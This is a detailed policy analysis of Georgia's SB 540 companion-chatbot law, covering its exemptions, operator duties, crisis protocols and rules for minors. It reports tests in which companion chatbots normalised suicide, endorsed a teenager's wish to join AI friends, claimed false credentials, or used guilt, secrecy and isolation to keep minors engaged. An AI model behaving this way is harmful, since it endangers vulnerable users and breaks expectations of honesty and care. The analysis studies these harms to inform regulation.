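Senate Bill 540 has no exemption for chatbots embedded in larger platforms, but it covers those chatbots only if they meet the law's definition. In the weeks before Governor Kemp signed the bill, Whiteboard Advisors, which publishes an education-policy newsletter, wrote that the lack of an exemption put "companies like Meta and Google squarely in scope". That conclusion does not follow from the missing exemption alone.

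Whiteboard Advisors' claim would have been reasonable a few weeks earlier. Transformer had linked the exemption to Meta and Google in March, when the Senate-passed version of the bill covered services that "primarily" simulate human conversation. That description fitted Meta AI inside Instagram well. The House then changed the definition, and by the time Whiteboard Advisors wrote, the bill covered only chatbots designed for a simulated relationship.

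Under the final text, each product needs its own analysis. Gemini is a general-purpose assistant in much the same position as ChatGPT, and so is Meta AI when it answers questions inside Instagram. Gemini may also qualify for the productivity exemption when it is part of business software.

Meta's AI Studio is more likely to be covered. It lets people create chatbots with their own personalities and memories, and users can reach them through Instagram. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* described a project to have these chatbots message users first, based on earlier conversations. Meta confirmed that it had tested these messages, according to TechCentral.ie. The Decoder reported that a chatbot could send one follow-up, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days.

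The project's training guidelines include a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic", who asks users whether they have found any new favourite soundtracks. The Maestro probably falls outside the law, because the question is unprompted but not obviously emotional, and taste in film music is not very personal. A chatbot that someone creates in AI Studio as a caring best friend has the same memory and could use the same follow-up feature to ask whether the user still feels lonely. If Meta allows that, the chatbot comes close to meeting all three parts of the definition. Meta could still argue that the relevant "system" is AI Studio as a whole, which also hosts chef and interior designer chatbots, and that it did not design the platform for companionship.

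Because the law lacks that exemption, it treats a companion inside a social network the same as one in its own app. With the exemption, Meta could have argued in that dispute that AI Studio's characters are a feature of Instagram, which is not a chatbot, and so fall outside the definition.

### Customer service, productivity and wellness

In its letter asking for a veto, CCIA called the definition "open-ended and subjective". It asked whether the bill would apply to customer-service chatbots, productivity tools with conversational interfaces, and wellness apps that respond to users about their goals. The complaint also has a constitutional side, which is separate from the question of coverage. The three examples are a useful test of the definition's wording, though some are stronger than others.

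A customer service chatbot loses its exemption only if it sustains a relationship with the user and is designed to elicit emotional attachment. If an airline's chatbot remembers that a passenger's last flight was cancelled and asks whether she is still upset about it, it behaves a little like the chatbots in the definition. It is still exempt, even if it remembers her for years, as long as the airline did not design it to elicit emotional attachment, which few airlines want to do.

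The law does not define "customer-service chatbot", so it is unclear which chatbots that exemption covers. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a support chatbot may also answer general questions or hold broader conversations, and that many bills do not specify whether a chatbot's primary purpose determines if it is covered. Georgia's exemption for productivity tools includes the word "primarily", but its customer-service exemption does not. It is therefore unclear whether a shop's chatbot that also chats about the customer's weekend is exempt. Even if it is not, the law would apply only if the chatbot met the law's definition.

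The productivity exemption protects most office software but leaves out consumer products, because it refers to "enterprise productivity". For example, a personal planner that cheerfully reminds its owner to go to the gym is not an enterprise tool. The best argument that the law doesn't cover the planner is that reminding someone of their plans does not simulate a relationship.

CCIA's argument is strongest for wellness apps. An app might ask every evening "How are you feeling today?", store the answers and refer to them the following week. Such an app retains information, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains a dialogue on personal matters, and no exemption mentions wellness. Whether the law covers it depends almost entirely on whether its maker designed it to simulate a "human-like relationship". An app with a named character who says it was thinking about the user probably meets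 that test, while a plain mood questionnaire with a chat window probably does not. Many products fall between these two, so their makers have good reason to want guidance from the Attorney General.

### Homework tutors

The educational exemption covers only tools that exist "solely" to support "specific curriculum aligned learning objectives". A tutor that teaches ninth-grade algebra and declines to discuss anything else is exempt. A chatbot that helps with any subject a student brings may not qualify, and one that also gives advice about friendships almost certainly does not.

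As with other products, losing the exemption does not by itself bring a chatbot under the law. A general homework helper that remembers which problems a student got wrong is personalising its lessons, not simulating a friend. A tutor sold as a "study buddy" is an uncertain case if it has a name and a personality, remembers a student's bad day at school and opens the next session by asking about it. Simulating platonic companionship is enough for the law to apply, so the company would have to show that the friendliness is a way of teaching and not a relationship in its own right. The law's text gives little help in telling the two apart.

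### Video-game characters

Two exemptions could apply to a game character that runs on a language model. One requires that the character be "not capable" of open-ended companionship or of discussing self-harm, suicide or sexually explicit conduct. A developer would struggle to prove this, because a determined player who gets past the filters can make a language model discuss almost anything. The other exemption, which covers games, films and theme parks, requires that the character "does not discuss" certain topics. This depends on what the character actually says, so a developer can test for it. But the list of topics is longer and includes mental health in general, so a game whose story is about depression might not qualify.

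An innkeeper in a fantasy game who sells potions and talks about dragons is covered by the entertainment exemption if its filters work, and it would not meet the law's definition anyway. A character in a dating game is a harder case. It may remember the player, ask about their feelings and simulate romance, but these are all part of the game's subject. If the character stays within the fiction, the developer has a plausible claim to the exemption. An exempt product falls outside the definition, so the rule against simulated romance with minors would not apply even to a 13-year-old player. The exemption does exclude discussion of "material harmful to minors", a phrase the law doesn't define, and the state might use that exclusion against the more explicit games. The game also loses the exemption if the character asks about the player's real day at school and keeps that conversation going.

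Both conditions could also penalize a safety measure. If a player types that they want to die, a responsible character should give a crisis hotline number. Under a literal reading, this might count as discussing self-harm or suicide, and the developer could lose its exemption. A court probably wouldn't punish a developer for giving the number, but cautious lawyers may want the Attorney General to confirm this.

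### Who is responsible for a covered chatbot

The law's duties fall on a chatbot's operator, which can be based anywhere. An operator is one that "owns, controls, or develops and makes available" the chatbot, and "makes available" may apply to all three verbs or only to "develops". If it applies only to "develops", a parent company that owns a companion app could be an operator even if a subsidiary offers the app to the public. Under either reading, a company that develops a chatbot but has no part in owning, controlling or offering it is not an operator.

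A hosting provider, app store or search engine is not liable "solely for providing access" to a companion chatbot that it does not directly operate or control. Apple is therefore not liable for Replika just because people can download it from the App Store. The protection would not cover Apple or Google for a companion they built and ran themselves, or Meta for characters that run on its own systems.

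Under the other provision, the law creates no liability for a company that develops a "conversational AI service" if a separate operator offers it to the public.

Suppose a small company pays OpenAI for access to a model and builds a companion called Maya on it. The company writes Maya's personality, stores her memories of each user, schedules her messages and sells the app in Georgia. The company is the operator, so it has all of the duties under SB 540. OpenAI is not liable under the law because it supplied the model but does not offer Maya to anyone. The app's cloud host and the store that distributes it are not liable either.

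The small company is then responsible for the output of a model it did not train. It can write stricter instructions, filter messages and limit what Maya remembers, and the "reasonable measures" standard presumably depends on how much it can control. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI sets boundaries for its models and lets developers direct their applications within them. In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI encouraged outside developers to follow some of its principles but did not require it. A companion that another company builds on OpenAI's models may therefore encourage emotional reliance, even though OpenAI itself is reluctant to create it.

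The developer clause does not apply to a company that trains a model and offers its own companion app directly, because there is no "separate operator." OpenAI would be in this position if it built and offered a companion itself.

Because of a drafting error, the developer clause uses the term "conversational AI service", which the final text never defines. The bill's first version did define it, and the clause dates from that version. The House technology committee replaced the term with "AI companion chatbot" almost everywhere but missed two places. The Rules Committee corrected the one in the rule against claiming to be human, but not the one in the developer clause.

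This makes no difference to Maya, since OpenAI is not an operator with or without the clause. It could matter to a studio that builds, runs and updates a complete companion that a celebrity offers to fans under her own name. The celebrity is an operator, and the studio may be one too because it arguably "controls" the chatbot. The clause gives the studio a defence if "conversational AI service" includes companion chatbots, but not if the term means only the general-purpose model underneath.

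Some companion chatbots have no operator. Quiroz-Gutierrez described ChatGPT users who were building their own replacements for GPT-4o. Someone who does this for private use is not making a chatbot available to anybody else, so nobody has to supply reminders or a crisis protocol. If they share the chatbot with other people in Georgia, they may become an operator, and the law makes no exception for hobbyists.

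## What must operators do for every user?

Four of SB 540's duties apply to users of all ages: the reminders, the crisis protocol, the public reporting and the ban on false professional claims. Several tests have found that companion apps seldom refer people in crisis to help, a problem the crisis protocol addresses. The case for regular reminders is much weaker, and some researchers think they could hurt the loneliest users.

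### When the reminders appear

Operators must give the reminder "clearly and conspicuously" at the start of each "interaction or session" and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The hourly interval for minors applies if the operator knows, or reasonably should have known, that the user is a minor. It also applies to all users if the operator directs or markets the chatbot to minors.

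If an adult opens a companion app at 7:00 pm and talks without a long pause until 1:30 am, the app must show the notice at 7:00 pm, 10:00 pm and 1:00 am. A 15-year-old who kept the same hours would see it seven times, once an hour from 7:00 pm to 1:00 am.

Suppose the adult stops for dinner at 8:30 pm and comes back at 9:15. The law does not define "session", so it is unclear whether the break ended one. The next notice is due at 9:15 if it did and at 10:00 if it didn't. An operator can satisfy both readings by showing a notice when the user returns and the next one three hours later, at 12:15 am. It would still have to decide how long a break must be to require a new notice, since nobody expects one after two minutes.

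The law doesn't define "interaction" either. The word can hardly mean each exchange of messages, because the notice would then come with every reply and the three-hour rule would have no purpose. It's less clear when an interaction begins if the app sends the first message. If a chatbot sends "Did you sleep well?" at 7:30 the next morning, the interaction could begin with that message or with the user's answer. A cautious operator would put a short disclosure in the chatbot's message.

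Under these rules, the number of notices depends more on how often people open the app than on how long they talk. Ten five-minute chats, hours apart, produce ten notices, while an adult gets only one during a conversation of two hours and fifty minutes. The long conversation is probably closer to what worried legislators.

### Do reminders change anything?

Reminders are meant to make people depend less on a chatbot by keeping them aware that it isn't human. Nobody seems to have published a trial of timed reminders in a companion app. The closest evidence, from experiments that labelled other chatbots as AI, suggests that reminders will do little for people who already know the chatbot isn't human.

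Nearly all adults probably know when they are talking with an AI chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. They randomly assigned participants to see no label, a prominent AI label, or the same label plus the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions. The label appeared on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout. Afterwards, 98–99% of each group, including the unlabelled one, said they had talked with an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

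The label alone had almost no effect. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one, and warmth toward the chatbot was also nearly the same. Participants did notice the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it recalled it correctly. When participants also learned what the chatbot was trying to do, support rose by only 6.3 points, and they rated the chatbot about five points colder than people who had seen only the label.

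This experiment involved a few minutes of political argument with a stranger's chatbot, so it is weak evidence about a teenager's months-long attachment. Still, it suggests a possible weakness in Georgia's notice, which must disclose what the chatbot is but not what its maker wants from the user. Users might learn something new from a notice that the app earns money from longer conversations, but nobody has shown that such a notice would work on a companion app.

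A label can matter when people would otherwise believe they are talking to a human. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 German university students. Participants answered a series of questions and, after each one, read a partner's answer to the same question. Real people had written some of the partners' answers in advance, and a language model had written the others. In the second study, which used only personal questions, the researchers also varied whether participants believed the partner was a human or an AI.

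Participants then rated their closeness to the partner by choosing from nine pictures of increasingly overlapping circles. The average was 3.72 when they believed the partner was an AI and 4.17 when they believed it was human, a small difference given how widely individual answers varied. During the 15-minute task, closeness grew by about 1.0 step among those who believed the partner was an AI and 1.2 steps among those who believed it was human. Believing the partner was an AI therefore slowed the growth of closeness slightly but did not stop it. Users of a companion app already know they are talking to an AI, so a reminder probably affects them less than the label affected these students.

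It is also uncertain how much dependence there is to prevent. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks after the study the word games had proved more habit-forming. Participants who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with others. Reminders might matter most to this group, but the trial did not test reminders.

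*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but found that the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. However, an average can hide serious harm to a few people, and a trial of 183 participants is too small to detect rare harms.

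### Could reminders hurt some users?

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that mandatory reminders might be harmful. Their reasons appear in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and in an interview with Campos-Castillo in Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*.

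The main concern is that a reminder may distress users who take comfort from a chatbot but feel sad that it isn't human, because it draws attention to that sadness. Laestadius says that for someone already isolated, it may backfire by "making them feel even more alone". Campos-Castillo adds that, in a more extreme case, a vulnerable person might see suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message, but the message isn't evidence that a reminder caused or strengthened the wish.

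The two researchers also suggest that reminders could deepen attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer, so reminding them that the listener is a machine might encourage them to confide more. The evidence is mixed. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked with two similar chatbots and told more to the one that researchers had introduced as human. The sample was very small, and people meeting a chatbot for the first time may behave differently from people who have used one for a year.

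*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) indirectly supports the concern about distress. It found that when companion apps were disrupted, users immediately expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts, and the changes were larger when the disruption removed features that sustained the relationship. But losing a companion is a much bigger event than reading the notice, so these results can't show how people would respond to it.

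Other researchers favour reminders that the chatbot is artificial. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of real conversation logs, recommends them alongside other limits such as pauses. It found that chatbots mirror users' emotions as they talk, which builds a bond and may displace human relationships. One participant quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) described this displacement, blaming character chatbots for making them "stop making friends" and become very lonely.

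*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers who rely too much on companions, takes a middle position. It recommends keeping replies warm and suited to the context while staying honest that the system isn't human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't want to abolish reminders either, but they want research into wording and timing, including when an app should pause them.

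SB 540 lets operators choose the wording of the notices but not pause them. If the three hours run out while a user is describing suicidal thoughts, the operator must still give the notice, but can combine it with an offer to connect the user with a person at a crisis line. An abrupt system message would also satisfy the law, but would probably be worse for the user.

The requirement costs operators little, and it may help people who are confused, such as young children or users whose chatbot has claimed to be a person (the law separately restricts such claims when the user is a minor). There is very little evidence that it reduces emotional dependence among adults.

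### What the crisis protocol must contain

An operator may not offer a companion chatbot in Georgia at all unless it "implements and maintains" a protocol for severe harm and related emotional crises. A document that nobody follows is therefore not enough. The protocol must include:

- reasonable methods of identifying expressions of severe harm or of self-harm related to eating disorders;
- automated or human responses that refer users to suitable crisis services, such as the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which people in the United States can call or text at any hour;
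- reasonable measures to prevent content that encourages, instructs in or normalises severe harm; and
- escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

"Severe harm" means significant injury from suicide, attempted suicide or self-harm, or significant physical injury from threats of violence. A user who threatens to hurt someone else can therefore trigger the protocol. Although the definition refers to injuries, "expressions of severe harm" must include statements about a risk of injury, because the protocol would be nearly useless if it applied only after someone was hurt.

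The law covers other emergencies less clearly. A user who discloses a sexual assault or shows signs of psychosis may be in a "related emotional crisis", but the law doesn't define that phrase. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

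The law also leaves "escalation" undefined. It could mean asking the user more directly about their safety, transferring them to a human moderator, calling emergency services or ending the conversation. Since the second item allows automated responses, an operator could try to comply without involving a person. A procedure that only shows the same hotline card again probably wouldn't count as escalation.

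### How an app detects a crisis

Apps commonly use a classifier, a model trained on examples to estimate how likely a message or conversation is to belong to a category. A crisis classifier might give "I'm dying of embarrassment" a score of 0.02 and a direct statement of suicidal intent a score of 0.97. The operator chooses a threshold, and the app responds whenever a score exceeds it. The app may show a card with the 988 number, switch to a more cautious model, or queue the conversation for a human reviewer.

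Single messages are often ambiguous, so a good system also considers what came before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use these notes in a later conversation if there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. In OpenAI's internal tests of difficult cases, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

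Researchers cited in Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* propose another design, a "Good Samaritan AI" independent of the companion that would watch for danger and direct users to support. Because this monitor would have no persona to maintain, it would not need to stay in character.

Any crisis detector will miss some crises and raise some false alarms, and adjusting its threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. False alarms are hard to avoid because crises are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or roughly 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025). The rate on companion apps may differ.

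Suppose a companion app has 100,000 weekly users and the same rate applies, so 150 of them are in crisis and 99,850 are not. The table compares the results at three thresholds. The error rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any imperfect detector.

| Threshold | In crisis and detected | In crisis and missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (detects 70%; false alarms for 0.1% of others) | 105 | 45 | 100 | 51% |
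| Medium (detects 90%; false alarms for 1%) | 135 | 15 | 999 | 12% |
| Low (detects 98%; false alarms for 5%) | 147 | 3 | 4,993 | 3% |

At the medium threshold, the detector correctly classifies about 99% of the people who are not in crisis, but seven out of eight alarms are false. Lowering the threshold finds 12 more people in crisis and adds about 4,000 false alarms.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what an alarm does. A false alarm that shows someone a phone number is a small annoyance, and 12 people are worth a great many of those. The burden is much greater if every alarm sends a private conversation to a human reviewer. At ten minutes per case, the medium threshold would require about 189 hours of reading a week, or five full-time reviewers, and the low threshold would require more than 20 reviewers. A false alarm that sends the police to someone's home is worse still. A sensible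 operator would therefore use a low threshold for showing the 988 number and a much higher one for intrusive steps. Georgia's law fits this approach because it requires escalation only for repeated or severe signs.

The problem grows if the app checks each message separately. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per message and independent errors, a user who sends 200 messages a week would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm every week. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but an acceptable rate per message still has to be far below 1%.

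SB 540 requires "reasonable methods" but does not set an error rate. The Attorney General could address this in guidance, though a single error rate would be hard to enforce without an agreed test.

### How chatbots respond in tests

Companion apps have done much worse than general-purpose assistants at referring people to help. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general-purpose assistants. One researcher posed as a teenager with each chatbot in three scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

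The companions referred the teenager to a specific resource in 5 of 45 conversations (11.1%), compared with 22 of 30 (73.3%) for the assistants. The paediatricians judged 22.2% of the companions' responses appropriate, compared with 83.3% of the assistants'. These figures combine the three scenarios, so they aren't rates for suicidal thoughts alone, and each chatbot was tested only once on each scenario.

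*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap a year later in a much larger test. The researchers, mainly from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, used a language model to play six people in distress, from teenagers to an elderly widow. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between May and July 2026. Half involved suicidal thoughts without a plan, and half involved an explicit plan. A second language model, GPT-5.4, checked the transcripts for nine kinds of harmful response, such as validating hopelessness or taking the place of professional care.

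In the conversations without a plan, crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general-purpose assistants. The table shows the share of all conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances | Does SB 540 probably cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% | Yes |
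| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% | Yes |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% | Yes |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | Not in ordinary use |
| Replika | 76.7% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | Not in ordinary use |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | Not in ordinary use |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | Not in ordinary use |

Georgia's definition therefore covers most of the worst performers. The exception is Grok, a general-purpose assistant that did about as badly as the companion apps. The law's crisis rules probably don't apply to ordinary use of Grok.

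The results also suggest that detecting risk isn't enough. Grok recognised the risk in 85.0% of conversations but still often responded harmfully. The companion apps often responded sympathetically without referring the user to anyone. When the simulated user had a plan, 70.8% of the companion apps' conversations contained at least one response that normalised suicide, moved the user closer to acting or gave harmful instructions. The third part of Georgia's protocol aims to prevent almost exactly this content. The operator of an app that performed like this in July 2027 would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable measures.

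The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions in the scoring guide, but an OpenAI language model scored the conversations, and OpenAI's own product was in the test. The simulated users also reflected life in Singapore, including its slang, which some chatbots may handle poorly. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between 5.4% and 82.9%, particularly since human doctors had found a similar gap.

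Teenagers' own reports support this. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Survey answers can't show what the chatbots generated, but the figure is high enough to take seriously.

Indirect statements are harder for chatbots to handle than explicit ones. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another review, finds that newer chatbots respond much better than older ones to direct statements from simulated young people, but that serious failures continue elsewhere. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, all ten chatbots reacted to explicit mentions of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl who spoke of joining her AI friends "in eternity". This is close to the danger Campos-Castillo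 described, and a detector that looks only for obvious words would miss it.

A referral may also achieve little if the user declines it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of 17 general-purpose chatbots. Each of the 2,550 scripted conversations began with a statement of suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user refused, up to ten times. Every conversation contained a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. This is better than the 82.9% in the Singapore test, perhaps because the opening statements were unmistakable.

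The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user first refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five available comparisons between two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is how companies already market companion apps.

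Repeating a referral more often isn't necessarily better. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but nearly all their replies after a refusal included a question about the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral, but only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject included a question about safety. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, 2.0% included a question about what was stopping them. Nepal and colleagues say that the best response to a refusal remains an open question. They tested the models without the instructions and filters that consumer apps may add, so the apps may perform differently.

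Georgia requires escalation for "repeated or severe" signs, which implies that one referral isn't always enough. An operator writing its protocol will have to decide what happens after a user refuses a referral, for example with the script's "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". A reasonable start would be to ask why the user doesn't want to call and offer to help with that obstacle.

### The published summary and the yearly count

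An operator must publish a plain-language summary of its protocol on its website and in the app. This will be new for some companies. Brewster and colleagues found that in 2025 only 7 of the 15 companion platforms had a published content policy on self-harm, while all 10 general-purpose assistants did.

The summary doesn't have to be very detailed. The law doesn't require operators to disclose trade secrets, so a company could probably withhold its thresholds and test results. A parent should still be able to learn whether a human ever reviews a conversation and what the app does if a warning sign appears again.

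Each year, the operator must also publish the total number of "crisis referral notifications" it issued in the previous calendar year, without identifying anyone. The law sets no publication date. The duty begins in July 2027, so many operators will probably publish their first count in 2028, covering 2027, when the law will have been in force for only six months.

The referral count can show whether a detection system works at all. An app with a million users that reports zero referrals almost certainly has a broken system. If a company doesn't change its methods, the count may also show a trend from year to year.

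Comparing companies will be much harder, because the number of referrals depends heavily on the detector. In the worked example above, with the same 150 people in crisis, the detector raises 205 alarms a week at the high threshold, 1,134 at the medium one and 5,140 at the low one. The app with the lowest count would miss the most people, so a newspaper that ranked companion apps by their referrals could easily call it the safest.

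The law also does not define what counts as one notification. If each recommendation of outside help counts, then in the scripted test by Nepal and colleagues, the total before the change of subject would have been about 11 per conversation for Gemini 3.7 Flash and about one for Claude Opus 5.5. If only a pop-up card counts, the total might have been zero for both. The law does not specify whether to count people or messages, or whether to include users outside Georgia.

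Even a consistent count would not show how many people the detector missed, how many alarms were false, or whether anyone called 988. The number would be much more informative if the operator also reported how many people used the app, how many different users received a referral, and how its detector performed on a standard test, but the law doesn't require any of this. The Attorney General may issue guidance on "crisis-resource disclosures", which could at least set a common method of counting.

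### Claiming to be a therapist

Fourth, an operator may not "knowingly and intentionally cause or program" a companion chatbot to represent that it is licensed, certified or otherwise authorised to provide professional mental health, behavioural health, medical or counselling services. The rule doesn't cover a chatbot that claims to be a lawyer or a financial adviser.

A law firm's summary, *Georgia Joins Other States in Regulating AI Companions*, describes a broader rule, under which chatbots "cannot make it appear that they are a licensed health care provider". The actual wording depends on what the operator knew and intended. This makes a large difference in practice, as four versions of the same false claim show:

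- A company writes a persona that begins "You are Dr Ellis, a licensed psychologist". This is a clear violation.
- A user asks an ordinary companion whether it is qualified, and the model makes up a licence number. The company didn't intend this, so it probably hasn't broken the rule.
- A user creates a character called Dr Ellis on a platform that hosts millions of characters, and writes the false credentials into it. The company supplied the software but not the claim. Unless it knew about the character and meant it to make the claim, the rule probably doesn't apply.
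- The company receives complaints about Dr Ellis and leaves the character online. It now knows about the claim, but the law requires intention as well. The state could argue that a company intends what it knowingly keeps offering, particularly if it recommends the character to users. The company would reply that failing to remove something is different from causing it.

The third and fourth cases matter most for Character.AI, which hosts tens of millions of user-made characters. If users had created the characters presented as psychotherapists that Megan Garcia described to the US Senate, Georgia's rule might not have applied to them. The legislature could have required reasonable measures to prevent false claims, as it did for many other kinds of output, but it chose a narrower ban.

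A chatbot can also act as a therapist without claiming a licence, and it is uncertain whether naming a character "Therapist" represents it as authorised to practise. The name doesn't guarantee better care. In the Singapore test, Character.AI's "Therapist" had the highest rate of frequent harmful responses, though only by a few points over the other two characters. But in the smaller test with the girl who spoke of "eternity", the eight therapy chatbots endorsed a teenager's harmful proposals in 25% of cases, compared with 58% for the two companions. A therapeutic role can evidently improve a chatbot's responses if the developers build it well, but a user can't tell from the name whether they have.

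The researchers cited by Maastricht University want stricter rules than Georgia's. They say chatbots should not impersonate therapists at all and should state clearly that they are not approved mental health tools. SB 540 doesn't require that statement, so a companion chatbot may discuss a user's depression as long as the operator hasn't programmed it to claim credentials.

The exception for authorised operators is slightly odd because it lets a clinic that is lawfully authorised to provide counselling program its companion chatbot to claim that the chatbot itself is licensed, even though the licence belongs to the clinic or its staff. The legislature probably meant to let licensed providers describe their services accurately. A careful clinic would have the chatbot identify the licensed professionals responsible for it, without claiming that the chatbot is licensed.

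## What must a chatbot not do with a minor?

With users under 18, an operator must take reasonable measures to keep its companion chatbot from posing as human, simulating romance, encouraging secrecy or isolation, acting hurt when the user leaves, and using certain techniques to prolong use. Tests have found companion apps doing nearly all of these things. Experiments on adults show that some of the techniques work, but there is much less evidence about how they affect minors over time.

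Most of the rules apply if the operator knows, or reasonably should have known, that the user is a minor. The rules on sex, romance, secrecy, isolation and simulated hurt also apply to any chatbot directed or marketed to minors. The rules on prolonging use cover techniques "directed to a minor" and don't mention the operator's knowledge, although the $10,000 penalty applies only to knowing violations.

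### Posing as human

This rule covers any statement that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking with a natural person. The law gives two examples: explicitly claiming to be human or sentient, and denying the required reminder.

If a 13-year-old asks a companion chatbot called Maya whether she is real, the chatbot may answer, "I'm an AI, but I can help you practise your speech." It may not answer, "Ignore that notice, I'm a girl in Savannah," because that reply makes both prohibited claims.

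A lot of companion talk falls in between. "I thought about you all day" implies an inner life without explicitly claiming one, and a reasonable adult who has just read a reminder wouldn't conclude that a human wrote it, though a nine-year-old might. The law doesn't specify whether the "reasonable person" is a child, which matters a good deal because the rule protects only children.

### Sex and romance

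Operators must try to prevent their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images, suggesting that the user engage in sexual conduct, sexually objectifying the user, simulating a romantic or sexual relationship with a minor, or role-playing romance between an adult and a minor.

The rule on simulated relationships is the broadest because it includes innocent romance, even with a character the user's own age. If a 15-year-old asks how to invite a classmate to a dance, the chatbot can suggest what to say, but it shouldn't agree to be her boyfriend. These rules don't stop it from discussing *Romeo and Juliet* or answering a health question about puberty.

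### Secrecy, isolation and simulated hurt

A chatbot may not encourage a minor to keep secrets from a parent, teacher or other trusted adult, though it may keep the minor's confidence itself. If a 14-year-old has failed a maths test and dreads telling her father, the chatbot can help her plan the conversation, and the operator doesn't have to inform him. But the chatbot may not say, "Let's keep this between us, he'd only take your phone."

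The rule on isolation works similarly. A chatbot may say "I'm glad you told me. Who could you sit with tomorrow?" but not "You don't need them when you have me." It can probably say "I'm always here to listen," because the law prohibits encouraging *exclusive* reliance on the chatbot for emotional support.

The chatbot also may not simulate distress, guilt, abandonment or loneliness when a user tries to end a conversation, use the app less, turn off notifications or delete an account. It can say "Good night, and good luck tomorrow" but not "You're leaving me alone again?" The same group of prohibitions covers statements encouraging self-harm, which the crisis protocol must address for users of every age.

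### Techniques for prolonging use

The last group has five items. The examples in the table are invented.

| Technique | Probably allowed | Probably not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a return for companionship or emotional support | "Here's the Spanish reminder you asked for" | "It's been two days and I miss our talks" |
| Excessive praise meant to deepen attachment or prolong use | "Your second paragraph is much clearer now" | "Nobody else I talk to is as special as you" |
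| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that frequent return is necessary | "Enjoy football practice" | "If you skip a day, we'll lose what we have" |
| Seeking gifts or purchases as necessary to the relationship | A shop sells a hat for the avatar at a stated price | "Buy me the bracelet so I know you still care" |
| Variable or unpredictable rewards meant to increase engagement | The same badge after every finished lesson | Surprise prizes that appear at random during chats |

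The rule against prompting minors to return for emotional support could discourage a useful practice. If a teenager has had a bad night, an operator might want the app to ask the next day how they are. Read literally, the rule could prohibit that message. A cautious operator could instead send a crisis line number or suggest talking to a trusted adult, since neither invites the teenager back to the chatbot.

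### What happens when users say goodbye

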